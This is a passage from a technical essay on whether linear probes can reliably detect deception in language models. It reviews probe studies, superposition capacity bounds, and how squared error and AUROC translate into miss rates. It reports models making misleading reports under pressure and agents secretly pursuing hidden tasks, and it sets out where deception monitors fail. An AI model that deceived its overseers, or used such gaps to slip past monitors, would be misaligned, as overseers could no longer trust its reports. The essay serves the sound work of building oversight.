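The belief option also needs a way to identify what a response asserts, and either a readout for each proposition or a procedure that produces one when needed. Whether current probes read beliefs is disputed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that existing lie-detection probes are unlikely to measure what a model believes. A general falsehood signal is easier to use, but harder to distinguish from its correlates. In *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research suspects that one of its probes partly detects text related to deception instead of text that deceives.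 Of the three options, only intent covers misleading truths, but it excludes habitual falsehoods, which are still lies under the definition used here.

We can compare two of these options using lies about what a model knows, because a lying model and an honest one can give the same reply. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, a detector that checked only whether the reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, had an AUROC of 0.916.

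Al Zami and colleagues then restricted the test to 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Directions computed from the model playing deceptive and honest characters scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.73. The researchers also built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.79. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

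This favours naming knowledge or belief over a general sense of playing a deceiver, at least for this kind of lie. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the topics. Performance was also far too low for a guarantee. With cut-offs that flagged 1% of honest answers, the knowledge direction caught an average of 21% of the lies in Llama's five datasets, and the best detector caught 47%.

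### Is deception one direction?

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether one readout could cover every kind of deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The data came from role-play, factual questions that the models were instructed to answer honestly or falsely, and cases in which a model's answer contradicted its estimated belief. On the factual questions, ordinary linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. When Kumar restricted the probe to the single direction along which the data varied most, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, and with the top five directions it was between 0.91 and 0.99. Kumar concludes that deception is not a single linear direction.

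A linear classifier on five components takes a weighted sum of them, which is still a readout of the full activations along a single direction. The k = 1 result shows only that the direction of greatest variation is not a good deception detector. Other single directions can be, since the ordinary probes on the same data each used one direction and worked almost perfectly.

Kumar's more relevant test required a probe trained on one kind of deception to reach 0.90 on the others. The probes failed, even after Kumar allowed the best layer to differ between kinds. But a readout fitted to some cases can miss others even when a different readout would handle them all, as the ninth response in the toy model illustrated. In Kumar's experiments with style, for example, probes trained on neutral prose averaged 0.485 on the largest model when it answered in styles such as pirate speech and sarcasm. After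 Kumar added four styles to the training data, one probe averaged 0.983 on four styles it had not seen. The labels are also imperfect. The models did not always follow the instruction to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" factual answers may have been correct.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, first released as *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, compared a general probe with specialised ones. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. By leaving out the last five tokens of each statement, they hoped to capture the intent to deceive and not the falsehood itself. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluff, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten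 datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic "deceptive person" instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Part of the last gain must come from choosing the best probe after seeing the results, but two checks suggest that it is not all luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best specialised probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. On artificial datasets built for each type, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 cases out of 16, where random rankings would give about three. However, the 16 types do not correspond to 16 separate signals, since the probes' scores fell into four clusters, plus a fifth of non-deceptive controls. In the tightest cluster, the probes for evasion, exaggeration,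 false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie correlated at 0.84 to 0.97.

The activations contained much more information than the specialised probes extracted. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A good readout therefore exists for each of those nine, but the result doesn't show whether one readout would work for all of them.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* compared training on three types of lie, namely fabrication, omission and exaggeration. No type was best overall. At the earlier of two layers, training on exaggeration worked best for detecting a model that misrepresents whether it is human, fabrication for deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, and omission for denials of hazardous knowledge. Training on all three together was never best.

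The same study found that five kinds of probe scored only 0.12 to 0.19 on the denials in Mistral Small, far below chance. It attributes this to the model representing a false denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. The results of Al Zami and colleagues suggest that the probes are possibly just giving denials low scores. Nearly all the lies in that dataset are denials and most of the honest answers are not, so a probe that did this would also fall far below chance, at about 0.08 on Llama's version of the dataset.

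The studies are evidence against the usual training methods, but not against the existence of one readout for every kind of deception. A more direct test would be to train a single readout on large samples of every known type, then measure its miss rate on new examples of each type separately.

### Joining readouts with "or"

An auditor without a universal readout can use several readouts and flag a response if any of them flags it. In the weekday example, no single linear readout in the plane recovers "Monday or Thursday", but a readout for Monday and another for Thursday recover it together. A hypothesis that allows several readouts is therefore easier to satisfy than one that requires a single readout.

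The first cost is in false alarms. Every false alarm comes from at least one readout, so if we add up the readouts' separate false alarms, we count each falsely flagged response at least once. With false-alarm rates f₁, f₂, …, fₖ, the combined rate satisfies

> combined false-alarm rate ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ.

Ten readouts that each flag 1% of honest responses together flag at most 10% of them. If their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If they all flag the same honest responses, it is 1%. Readouts as closely correlated as those in the tightest cluster above would probably have a combined rate well below the sum of their individual rates.

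Keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 1% without relying on such overlap requires holding each of the ten readouts to 0.1%, which makes them miss more deception. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a readout that catches 95% of its type of deception at a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 81% at 0.1%.

For misses, the argument has two premises. Let yᵢ(x) be 1 if response x is deception of type i, and let tᵢ be the threshold of the matching readout. Then every deceptive response is flagged if, for every x in S:

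> **Coverage:** if y(x) = 1, then yᵢ(x) = 1 for at least one type i.
>
> **Detection:** if yᵢ(x) = 1, then wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ ≥ tᵢ.

Only the second premise is about linear readouts. The first is the *coverage clause*, the claim that every deceptive response belongs to a type that some readout tracks. If a share q of deceptive responses belongs to no listed type, and each readout misses at most a share m of its own type, then

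> combined miss rate ≤ q + (1 − q) × m.

With q = 5% and m = 1%, the limit is 5.95%, which exceeds the 5.2% that the auditor in the earlier example could tolerate. Perfect readouts would reduce the limit only to 5%.

### Why coverage is the hardest clause to support

Researchers can test the detection clause by collecting examples of a type and measuring how many of them the readout for that type misses. This method cannot establish coverage, because researchers have no examples of a type that nobody has thought of. Better probes and larger samples of the known types do not change q.

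Al Zami and colleagues started from a published set of eight deceptive characters that turned out to be incomplete. All eight lied by controlling what they disclosed, and none denied knowing something. The gap came to light because a dataset of false denials already existed. On that dataset, the direction built from the eight characters scored 0.59 at the model's middle layer and 0.15 at the layer the benchmark uses. Adding ten new characters, four of them deniers, raised the middle-layer score to 0.91. However, directions built from random characters did about as well, and the improvement followed the wording of the denials.

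Some evidence suggests that a readout can catch types of deception outside its training data. Natarajan and colleagues found that many of their probes scored well on evasion, hoax and forgery, whichever type they were trained on, and suggest that several types share part of the signal. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five of six datasets and tested them on the sixth, with an average AUROC of 0.85. An auditor could extend this approach by holding out each known type in turn and measuring how much of it the remaining readouts catch. The result would still cover only types that people can already name and elicit, and a model's unknown ways of deceiving may not resemble them.

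The difficulty remains however finely we divide deception into types. Broad types make it easier to argue that the list covers every case, but each readout then has to track a varied collection of responses. Narrowing the types makes each readout's task easier, but the list is more likely to have gaps. If each type is narrowed to a single response, a readout can pick out almost any response in a modest test set, so a long enough list would pass the test perfectly without giving any evidence about deployment.

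Coverage can also be true by logic, if deceptive responses are divided into those that contain a statement the model believes to be false and those that do not. The detection clause is then harder to satisfy, because it requires a readout that recognises every way of misleading people with true statements.

A more practical option is to narrow the claim. In the example from Cooney and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model believes it has the goal of copying itself. If the auditor asks the model that question and accepts only yes or no, the only deception the claim has to cover is a false answer. Coverage then holds by construction, and a readout of that one belief would be enough. The guarantee would apply only to that answer, not to anything misleading the model writes elsewhere.

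## Interference between concepts that share a layer

A readout for one narrow belief has to work while the model represents everything else about the text, such as its topic, language and tone, in the same layer. A layer with d activations has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language models probably represent many more concepts than that, which researchers call *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks and pointed out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular vectors that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. These vectors still overlap slightly, so a readout for one concept also responds a little to others, an unwanted response called *interference*.

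Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example with three concepts in two dimensions, whose vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. Suppose that the concepts are deception, fiction and quotation, and that we read along deception's own vector:

| Active concepts | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Readout for deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
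| Fiction | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| Fiction and quotation | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Deception | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Deception and fiction | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 |

When at most two of the three concepts are active, a threshold of 0.25 detects deception without mistakes. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the activations are the same as when none is active, so no detector could tell the two cases apart.

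### The error as a sum

In the 2022 formula, the activations of a layer that stores m concepts are the sum z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ, where zⱼ is the strength of concept j and vⱼ is its vector. Let concept 1 be deception. If we scale the readout vector w so that w·v₁ = 1 and leave out the constant b, then

> w·h(x) = z₁ + z₂(w·v₂) + z₃(w·v₃) + … + zₘ(w·vₘ).

The term z₁ is the target, and the rest is error. Each other active concept contributes to the error its strength times its overlap with the readout vector, w·vⱼ. A positive total error can make an honest response look deceptive, and a negative total can hide a deception. Real activations may also contain a remainder that no concept vector accounts for, which adds another error term that the calculations below omit.

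Some overlap is unavoidable when the number of concepts, m, is larger than the number of dimensions, d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the squared overlap between a readout and another concept's vector, averaged over all such pairs, is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For a million concepts in 5,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore at least about 0.014. The random vectors tested in the paper came within 0.05% of the minimum, so careful design can barely reduce this average further.

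An overlap of 0.014 is harmless on its own, but many concepts are active at once. If 50 of them are active at full strength and their overlaps all have the same sign, the error is 50 × 0.014, or about 0.7. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the error is typically √50 × 0.014, or about 0.1. The bounds below differ mainly in whether they have to cover the case where all the signs agree.

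### Every concept on every input

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for all m readouts to stay within a tolerance ε on every input with at most k active concepts. Strengths lie between −1 and 1, and a designer may choose the concept vectors and the readouts freely. For a fixed tolerance, and ignoring constant factors, the answers are:

| Decoding | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Linear | k² log m are enough, and (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary |
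| Non-linear | k log(m/k) are enough |

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random concept vectors. Every entry is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and each concept is read out with its own vector. The overlap between two such vectors is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the size of the overlap exceeds a limit μ with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of concepts, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). This chance is below 1 once d is larger than 4 ln(m)/μ², so some choice of vectors keeps every overlap within μ. If μ = ε/k, the error is less than ε, because at most k concepts are active and each contributes less than ε/k. The required d is then about 4k² ln(m)/ε².

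The lower bound is harder to prove because it has to cover every choice of vectors and readouts. The proof uses a table of all the overlaps, with a row for each readout and a column for each concept vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each readout has to respond to its own concept. The table has rank at most d, so every row is a combination of the same d rows. In 2003 Noga Alon published a proof that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, at least one entry off the diagonal is therefore larger than ε/k.

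A single large overlap need not break the tolerance, so the proof must show that some row contains many. Alon's result also applies to the smaller table for any group of m/(4k + 1) concepts, so every such group contains an interfering pair. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 50, the groups have about 5,000 members. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, implies that there must be at least 100 million interfering pairs for every group to contain one. Since the table has a million rows, some readout must have large overlaps with at least 100 concepts, and 50 of those overlaps must have the same sign. On an input where exactly those 50 concepts are active, the error exceeds 50 × ε/50 = ε.

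Garg and colleagues do not work out the constant in the lower bound, so the bound describes how the required width grows but does not give a number of dimensions. They also prove a version for concepts that are either present or absent, which requires only that some threshold separate the two cases for each concept. The required width grows at the same rate in this version if k is less than √m.

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements when most of their components are zero. The decoder finds the smallest set of concept strengths, by total size, that would produce the observed activations. It does better than a linear readout because it accounts for all the concepts together. If fiction explains part of the activations, the decoder assigns that part to fiction, whereas a linear readout applies the same weights whatever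 other concepts are active.

This decoder needs all m concept vectors, and nobody has such a list for a language model. *Sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to break activations down into learned concept vectors, estimate them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) finds that these autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and attributes the failure more to the learned vectors than to the decoding step. It also notes that a boundary that is linear in the concepts need not stay linear once a layer compresses them into fewer dimensions.

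### Most inputs

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaces "every input" with "most inputs". The concept vectors are independent random vectors of length 1, and each readout is again its concept's own vector. For any set of at most k active concepts that we fix in advance, all m readouts stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

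> d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ).

For a fixed tolerance and failure chance, the required dimension d grows as k log m instead of k² log m. It grows more slowly because the overlaps between random concept vectors have random signs and partly cancel, so the variance of one readout's error is at most k/d. Vompa shows that the error exceeds ε with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this bound over m readouts and keeping the total below the allowed failure chance gives the required d.

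The result doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it allows a layer to fail on some sets of active concepts. There are more than 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 concepts from a million. A layer that failed on only one set in a thousand would still fail on more than 10²³² sets.

The probability is taken over the random draw of the concept vectors as well as the input. The theorem therefore describes a population of random layers, while an auditor has one layer whose vectors training has already fixed. If the auditor's layer were a random draw and the inputs did not depend on its vectors, the theorem would still be informative. With δ = 0.001, the failure rate averaged over draws would be at most 0.1%, so at most 10% of draws could fail on more than 1% of inputs.

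The data that shape a trained layer's concept vectors also determine which concepts occur together, so overlaps between related concepts may not cancel as they tend to among random vectors. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar vectors, but describes the connection to language models as speculative. Suppose that ten concepts tend to accompany a certain kind of lie, and each has an overlap of −0.06 with the deception readout. Together they lower the score by 0.6, several times the typical error from 50 random concepts in 5,000 dimensions.

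Borobia and colleagues measured how far trained vectors depart from random ones, using 40 published sets from language models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. Even with the best linear readouts, the average squared overlap in every set was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. At some number of active features between 13 and 45, depending on the set, there was also at least one feature that no linear readout could recover on every input. For random vectors of the same shape, this number was 4 to 40 higher.

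The fitting procedure does not seem to cause the excess, because autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model had an excess of only 0.4% to 0.7%. These comparisons use estimated vectors, which may not be the model's own concepts, and the failure points describe the worst-placed feature in each set. The comparisons still show that random vectors can make a trained layer look more readable than it is.

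### A million concepts, fifty at a time

To apply the bounds, suppose a layer stores a million concepts as random unit vectors, each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and at most 50 are active at once. We want an error below 0.5, with at most a 0.001 chance of failure. We call an input "typical" if its active concepts have no special relation to the concept vectors.

| What must hold | Formula | Dimensions |
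|---|---|---|
| One readout, typical inputs | (2k/ε²) × ln(2/δ) | about 3,000 |
| All readouts, typical inputs | (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) | about 8,600 |
| One readout, worst combination of concepts | (2k²/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) | about 430,000 |
| All readouts, worst combination of concepts | (2k²/ε²) × ln(m²/δ) | about 690,000 |

The last two rows use the simple overlap bound, which requires every overlap to be below 0.5/50 = 0.01. For those rows, the chance of failure accounts only for the random draw of the vectors.

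Covering every readout on typical inputs, instead of just one, multiplies the requirement by 2.8, while covering the worst combination for one readout multiplies it by about 140. The number of active concepts matters much more than the total number stored. Storing 100 million concepts instead of one million raises the figure of 8,600 to about 10,400. Allowing 100 concepts to be active at once instead of 50 doubles the figures for typical inputs and quadruples those for the worst combination.

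All these widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might be enough. A bell-curve approximation, which closely matched Vompa's simulations when failures were rare, reduces 3,000 to about 2,200. The figure of 430,000 is looser still, because it was calculated as if all 50 overlaps were at the limit. Among a million random overlaps, the 50 largest average about 4.1/√d, so a more careful calculation gives about 170,000 dimensions. That is still far more than the thousands of activations in a typical layer.

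In a layer with 5,000 activations, one random readout would therefore be reliable on typical inputs but not on all of them. The 50 concepts that interfere with it most would together shift its score by about 2.9, and about eight well-chosen concepts would shift it by 0.5.

An auditor can fit a readout w that avoids this interference from some concepts, but doing so increases the interference from others. With random concept vectors in 5,000 dimensions, we can choose w to have exactly zero overlap with any 4,000 other concepts. Only about a fifth of the squared length of deception's vector then remains, so we have to scale w up to keep its response to deception at 1. This increases its typical overlap with each concept outside the 4,000 from 0.014 to 0.032. If 50 of those outside concepts are active, the typical error rises from 0.1 to 0.22. Fitting a probe to suppress interference on familiar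 text can therefore increase its error on unfamiliar text.

### A clean dimension for one concept

The lower bound applies to a layer in which *every* concept must be readable. Its proof shows that at least one readout fails when the layer is too narrow, but not necessarily the one for deception. A network could reserve the activation h₁ for deception and store the other 999,999 concepts in the remaining dimensions. The readout w = (1, 0, 0, …) would then have zero overlap with those concepts and zero error for any combination of active concepts.

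Borobia and colleagues prove the general version. If a concept's vector is not a weighted sum of the other concepts' vectors, some linear readout can detect it however many concepts are active. For concepts that fall short of this, they use a number between 0 and 1 called *leverage*, which measures how much of a direction a concept has to itself. With the best readout for a concept, the squared overlaps with all the other concepts add up to

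> 1/leverage − 1.

The leverages of all the concepts add up to d, the number of dimensions. With a million concepts in 5,000 dimensions, the average leverage is 0.005, which gives a sum of 199. A concept with a dimension to itself has leverage 1 and a sum of 0. The other concepts then share the remaining 4,999 dimensions, which raises the sum for a concept with average leverage only from 199 to about 199.04.

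The narrow hypothesis, that one named concept is linearly accessible, can therefore hold at any layer width, and reserving a dimension for that concept would barely affect the other concepts. The capacity theorems can't refute this hypothesis, but they don't support it either, because they describe which arrangements can exist and not which one training will produce.

### What training tends to produce

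The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes gave a concept its own dimension when it was both important and common. In one experiment, five concepts of different importance had to share two dimensions. When the concepts were active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

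Deception is probably not common in most models' responses, so it would have to be important to get its own dimension. Shi and colleagues describe Scherlis and co-authors' analysis of a related toy model, in which a sufficiently important concept does get one. In these models, "importance" is a weight the experimenter puts on errors about a concept. Ordinary language-model training has no such weight for deception. It rewards a precise representation of deception only to the extent that this improves the model's outputs.

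In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy networks on 10,000 equally important concepts, with about 50 active at a time. Below a critical width, training left some concepts with vectors near zero, and when concepts varied in frequency, the more common ones were more likely to get a substantial vector. Above that width, every concept had a vector. For m concepts with k active at a time, the critical width grows as k log(m/k), which is about 500 dimensions for the million-concept example, up to a constant factor. If language models behave similarly, training can give every concept a vector in a layer that is far too narrow for linear readouts to recover all of them on every input.

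The training objective also makes a large difference. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with 400 activations on an artificial task with 800 features. When training minimised the squared error, a linear readout could reliably recover the worst-placed feature only if no other feature was active. When training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the readout could do so with up to ten features active. With random vectors, the limit was eight. But both objectives are averages over training inputs, so they give little weight to rare combinations of concepts.

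Shi and colleagues explain that two concepts that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little harm to the network's average performance. Suppose training gave deception and legal boilerplate opposite directions. In a deceptive response written as legal boilerplate, the two would cancel, and the readout along deception's vector would give 0 and miss the deception. If each concept appears in one response in 1,000, independently of the other, both appear in one response in a million. A test on 100,000 ordinary responses would have about a 90% chance of including no such case.

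## From readout error to a bound on missed deception

Interference undermines a guarantee only when it pushes a deceptive response's score below the threshold. To bound how often this happens, we have to turn the hypothesis's bound on readout error into a bound on the miss rate. The bound we get depends heavily on how the hypothesis measures error. We assume for now that responses in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test.

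### A limit on every error

Write r(x) for the readout's score, w·h(x) + b, and let the detector flag every response that scores at least 1/2. The strictest hypothesis, which follows the worst-case definition of Garg and colleagues, is that for some tolerance ε below 1/2,

> |r(x) − y(x)| ≤ ε for every response x.

A deceptive response then scores at least 1 − ε > 1/2, and an honest one at most ε < 1/2. As in the toy guarantee, there are no misses or false alarms, however rare deception is.

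The margin 1/2 − ε can absorb errors the hypothesis doesn't cover, such as those from rounding the activations to save memory. If an error moves the activations by a distance δ, the score changes by at most δ times the length of w, so no verdict changes as long as δ is below (1/2 − ε) divided by that length. The weights of the toy readout, (0.3, 0.1), have length 0.32. With ε = 0.45 the margin is 0.05, and a shift of 0.16 in the activations can use it up. With ε = 0.3 the margin is 0.2, and it takes a shift of 0.63. For comparison, the honest and deceptive averages in that example are 3.2 apart.

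### A limit on the average error

A test can establish the average error much more easily than a limit on the error for every response. Lee and colleagues' definition limits an average loss but leaves the choice of loss open. A common choice is the squared error, (r(x) − y(x))². Let η be its average over all responses, so that √η is a typical error, such as 0.1 when η = 0.01.

A missed deceptive response scores below 1/2 when its target is 1, and a false alarm scores at least 1/2 when its target is 0. Every wrong verdict therefore has an error of at least 1/2 and a squared error of at least 1/4. If all the squared errors average η, then

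> share of wrong verdicts ≤ 4η.

With η = 0.01, the detector is wrong about at most 4% of responses. But all of those mistakes could be misses. If a fraction p of responses is deceptive, the missed ones make up p times the miss rate of all responses, and this product cannot exceed 4η. Hence

> miss rate ≤ 4η/p.

When one response in 1,000 is deceptive (p = 0.001), η = 0.01 gives an upper limit of 40 on the miss rate, which guarantees nothing because a miss rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, we would need η ≤ 0.01 × 0.001/4 = 0.0000025, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.0016.

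A better proof would not help, because some very accurate readouts miss every deceptive response. For example, a readout that is exact on honest responses and gives every deceptive one a score of 0.499 has an η of about 0.00025, one fortieth of the allowed 0.01.

Ordinary fitting methods can produce such readouts. Suppose the activations separate deceptive from honest responses well enough that some threshold catches 95% of the deceptive ones with 1% false alarms, and that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If we fit a readout by least squares to responses of which a fraction p = 0.001 are deceptive, the deceptive ones get an average score of only about 0.017. Predicting close to 0 for every response keeps the squared error low, so at a threshold of 1/2 the detector misses practically all deception. Fitting the same readout to equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses gives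 average scores of about 0.9 and 0.1.

The value of p also differs greatly between models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, while putting them under pressure, for example through a faulty tool or an order from a supposed authority. An automated judge then compared each model's report with the record of what it had done. Among the runs it could classify, the judge found misleading reports in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. With η = 0.01, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-6 Astra it would be 2.3, which again guarantees nothing because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. The same average accuracy therefore guarantees less for a model that deceives less often. In ordinary use, without deliberate pressure, p is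 probably lower still.

A different loss does not remove the problem. If the loss counts only wrong verdicts, the factor of 4 disappears, but the division by p remains.

### A limit for deceptive responses alone

The remedy is to average over deceptive responses only. Let η₁ be the mean squared error on those responses. The same argument, applied within this group, gives

> miss rate ≤ 4η₁.

A miss rate of at most 1% now requires η₁ ≤ 0.0025, which means a typical error of at most 0.05. This tolerance is 1,000 times looser than 0.0000025 and doesn't depend on p, which nobody knows for a deployed model.

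A large η₁ may barely change the overall average η, because η weights η₁ by p. If η₀ is the mean squared error on honest responses, then η = pη₁ + (1 − p)η₀. At p = 0.001, an η₁ of 0.25 is large enough for the detector to miss every deceptive response, but it adds only 0.00025 to η. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids this mixing by defining a monitor's missed detections over unsafe cases only and its false alarms over safe cases only.

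Some studies use a different denominator. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an "undetected deception rate", the share of *all* responses that are deceptive and not flagged by the detector. The limit 4η applies directly to this rate. The rate is a sensible measure of how much deception gets through, but it is low for any model that rarely lies, even if the detector catches nothing. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the rate cannot exceed 0.1%.

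Separate tolerances also show what we gain and lose by moving the threshold. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, a miss requires an error of more than 1 − t and a false alarm an error of at least t, so

> miss rate ≤ η₁/(1 − t)² and false-alarm rate ≤ η₀/t².

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the tolerance needed for a 1% miss rate from 0.0025 to 0.0049, but keeping false alarms to 1% then requires η₀ ≤ 0.0009 instead of 0.0025.

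### What an assumption about the tail adds

These bounds hold even for the worst distribution of errors with a given average. Suppose the typical error on deceptive responses is 0.1, so that a miss requires an error five times as large. *Chebyshev's inequality*, which gives the same result as 4η₁ here, limits the share of errors at least c times the typical size to 1/c², which is 4% for c = 5. The bound on the miss rate becomes much stronger if we also assume that large errors are much rarer than small ones.

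Now assume that the errors average zero and have a *Gaussian-type tail*, meaning that large errors become rare at least as fast as the following formula requires, where σ is the typical error:

> share of deceptive responses that score at least s below target ≤ exp(−s²/(2σ²)).

With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. The limit is 10,000 times lower than Chebyshev's for the same typical error. The assumption also relaxes the tolerance needed for a miss rate of 1%:

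| What the hypothesis limits | Mean squared error needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all responses, with p = 0.001 | 0.0000025 | 0.0016 |
| Average over deceptive responses | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Average over deceptive responses, with a Gaussian-type tail | 0.027 | 0.16 |

The bound in the last row is low mainly because of the tail assumption, which a measured average error cannot justify. Suppose a readout is exact on 99% of deceptive responses and gives a score of 0 to the other 1%, which belong to a type missing from its training data. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the typical error is again 0.1. But the miss rate is 1%, about 2,700 times the bound under the Gaussian-type tail assumption. A test on 100 deceptive responses has a 37% chance of including none of the unusual type, in which case the measured error would be zero.

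Vompa's bound for random concept vectors has a Gaussian-type tail, but a trained layer's vectors need not behave like random ones. Vompa's simulations support the formula only where failures are fairly common. They used 40,000 trials per setting and counted only settings with at least 100 failures, so the lowest failure rate they could test was 0.25%, more than 600 times higher than 4 in a million. Anyone who relies on such a tail for a deception readout needs evidence about that readout, down to the failure rates that the guarantee uses.

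### Why AUROC gives no comparable limit

Papers on deception probes more often report AUROC than squared error. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks responses, and it can be high even when no useful threshold would catch some group of deceptive responses. Suppose that 99% of deceptive responses score above every honest response, while the other 1% score below every honest response. A random deceptive response then outranks a random honest one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But a threshold low enough to catch any of the remaining 1% would also flag every honest response.

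Misplaced honest responses can cause the detector to miss more deception. Suppose 1% of honest responses score above every deceptive response and the rest score below all of them. The AUROC is again 0.99. If we set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, the detector flags exactly those honest responses and misses all the deceptive ones.

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the range of AUROC values that are compatible with a detector's performance at one threshold. The upper end of that range can be rearranged into

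> miss rate × false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − AUROC.

To see why, pick a random deceptive response and a random honest one. If the detector misses the first and flags the second, it has ranked the pair wrongly. The left-hand side is the chance of this, and the right-hand side is the chance of any wrong ranking, if we ignore ties. With an AUROC of 0.99 and 1% false alarms, the limit on the miss rate is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so any miss rate is possible. The auditor who needed a miss rate below about 5.2% at 1% false alarms would need an AUROC of at least 0.9995.

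A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most positive cases when its threshold allows few false alarms. Zhang and colleagues replayed runs by Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on GLM's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the 37 runs that contained such claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

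Detectors with similar AUROCs can also have very different miss rates at the same false-alarm rate. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained detectors, most of them non-linear, on 152,980 transcripts and tested them on agents secretly pursuing a second task. In one set of test environments, their best detector had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read the agents' actions. But on one agent, with false alarms at 1% for both, a detector that read activations flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a text monitor did.

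Choosing the threshold with the lowest overall error rate may also work poorly for catching rare cases. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) gives an example of a medical test with an AUROC of 0.99. If 2.5% of people have the disease, the threshold chosen this way misses 39% of those who have it. If 1% have it, the chosen threshold classifies everyone as healthy.

### What an alarm means when deception is rare

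A low miss rate does not make alarms trustworthy. Consider a detector that catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones, applied to a million responses of which one in 10,000 is deceptive:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. In general,

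> share of alarms that are correct = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f),

where m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Each alarm is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of deception by 95. But those odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so they end up at about 1 to 105.

Raising the threshold makes the alarms more reliable but increases the miss rate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches only 54% of deceptive responses when the threshold is high enough for half the alarms to be correct. The limits on the miss rate don't account for the work of investigating 10,094 alarms, and a developer who cannot do that work will be tempted to give up some of the guarantee. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem for their detectors in realistic use.

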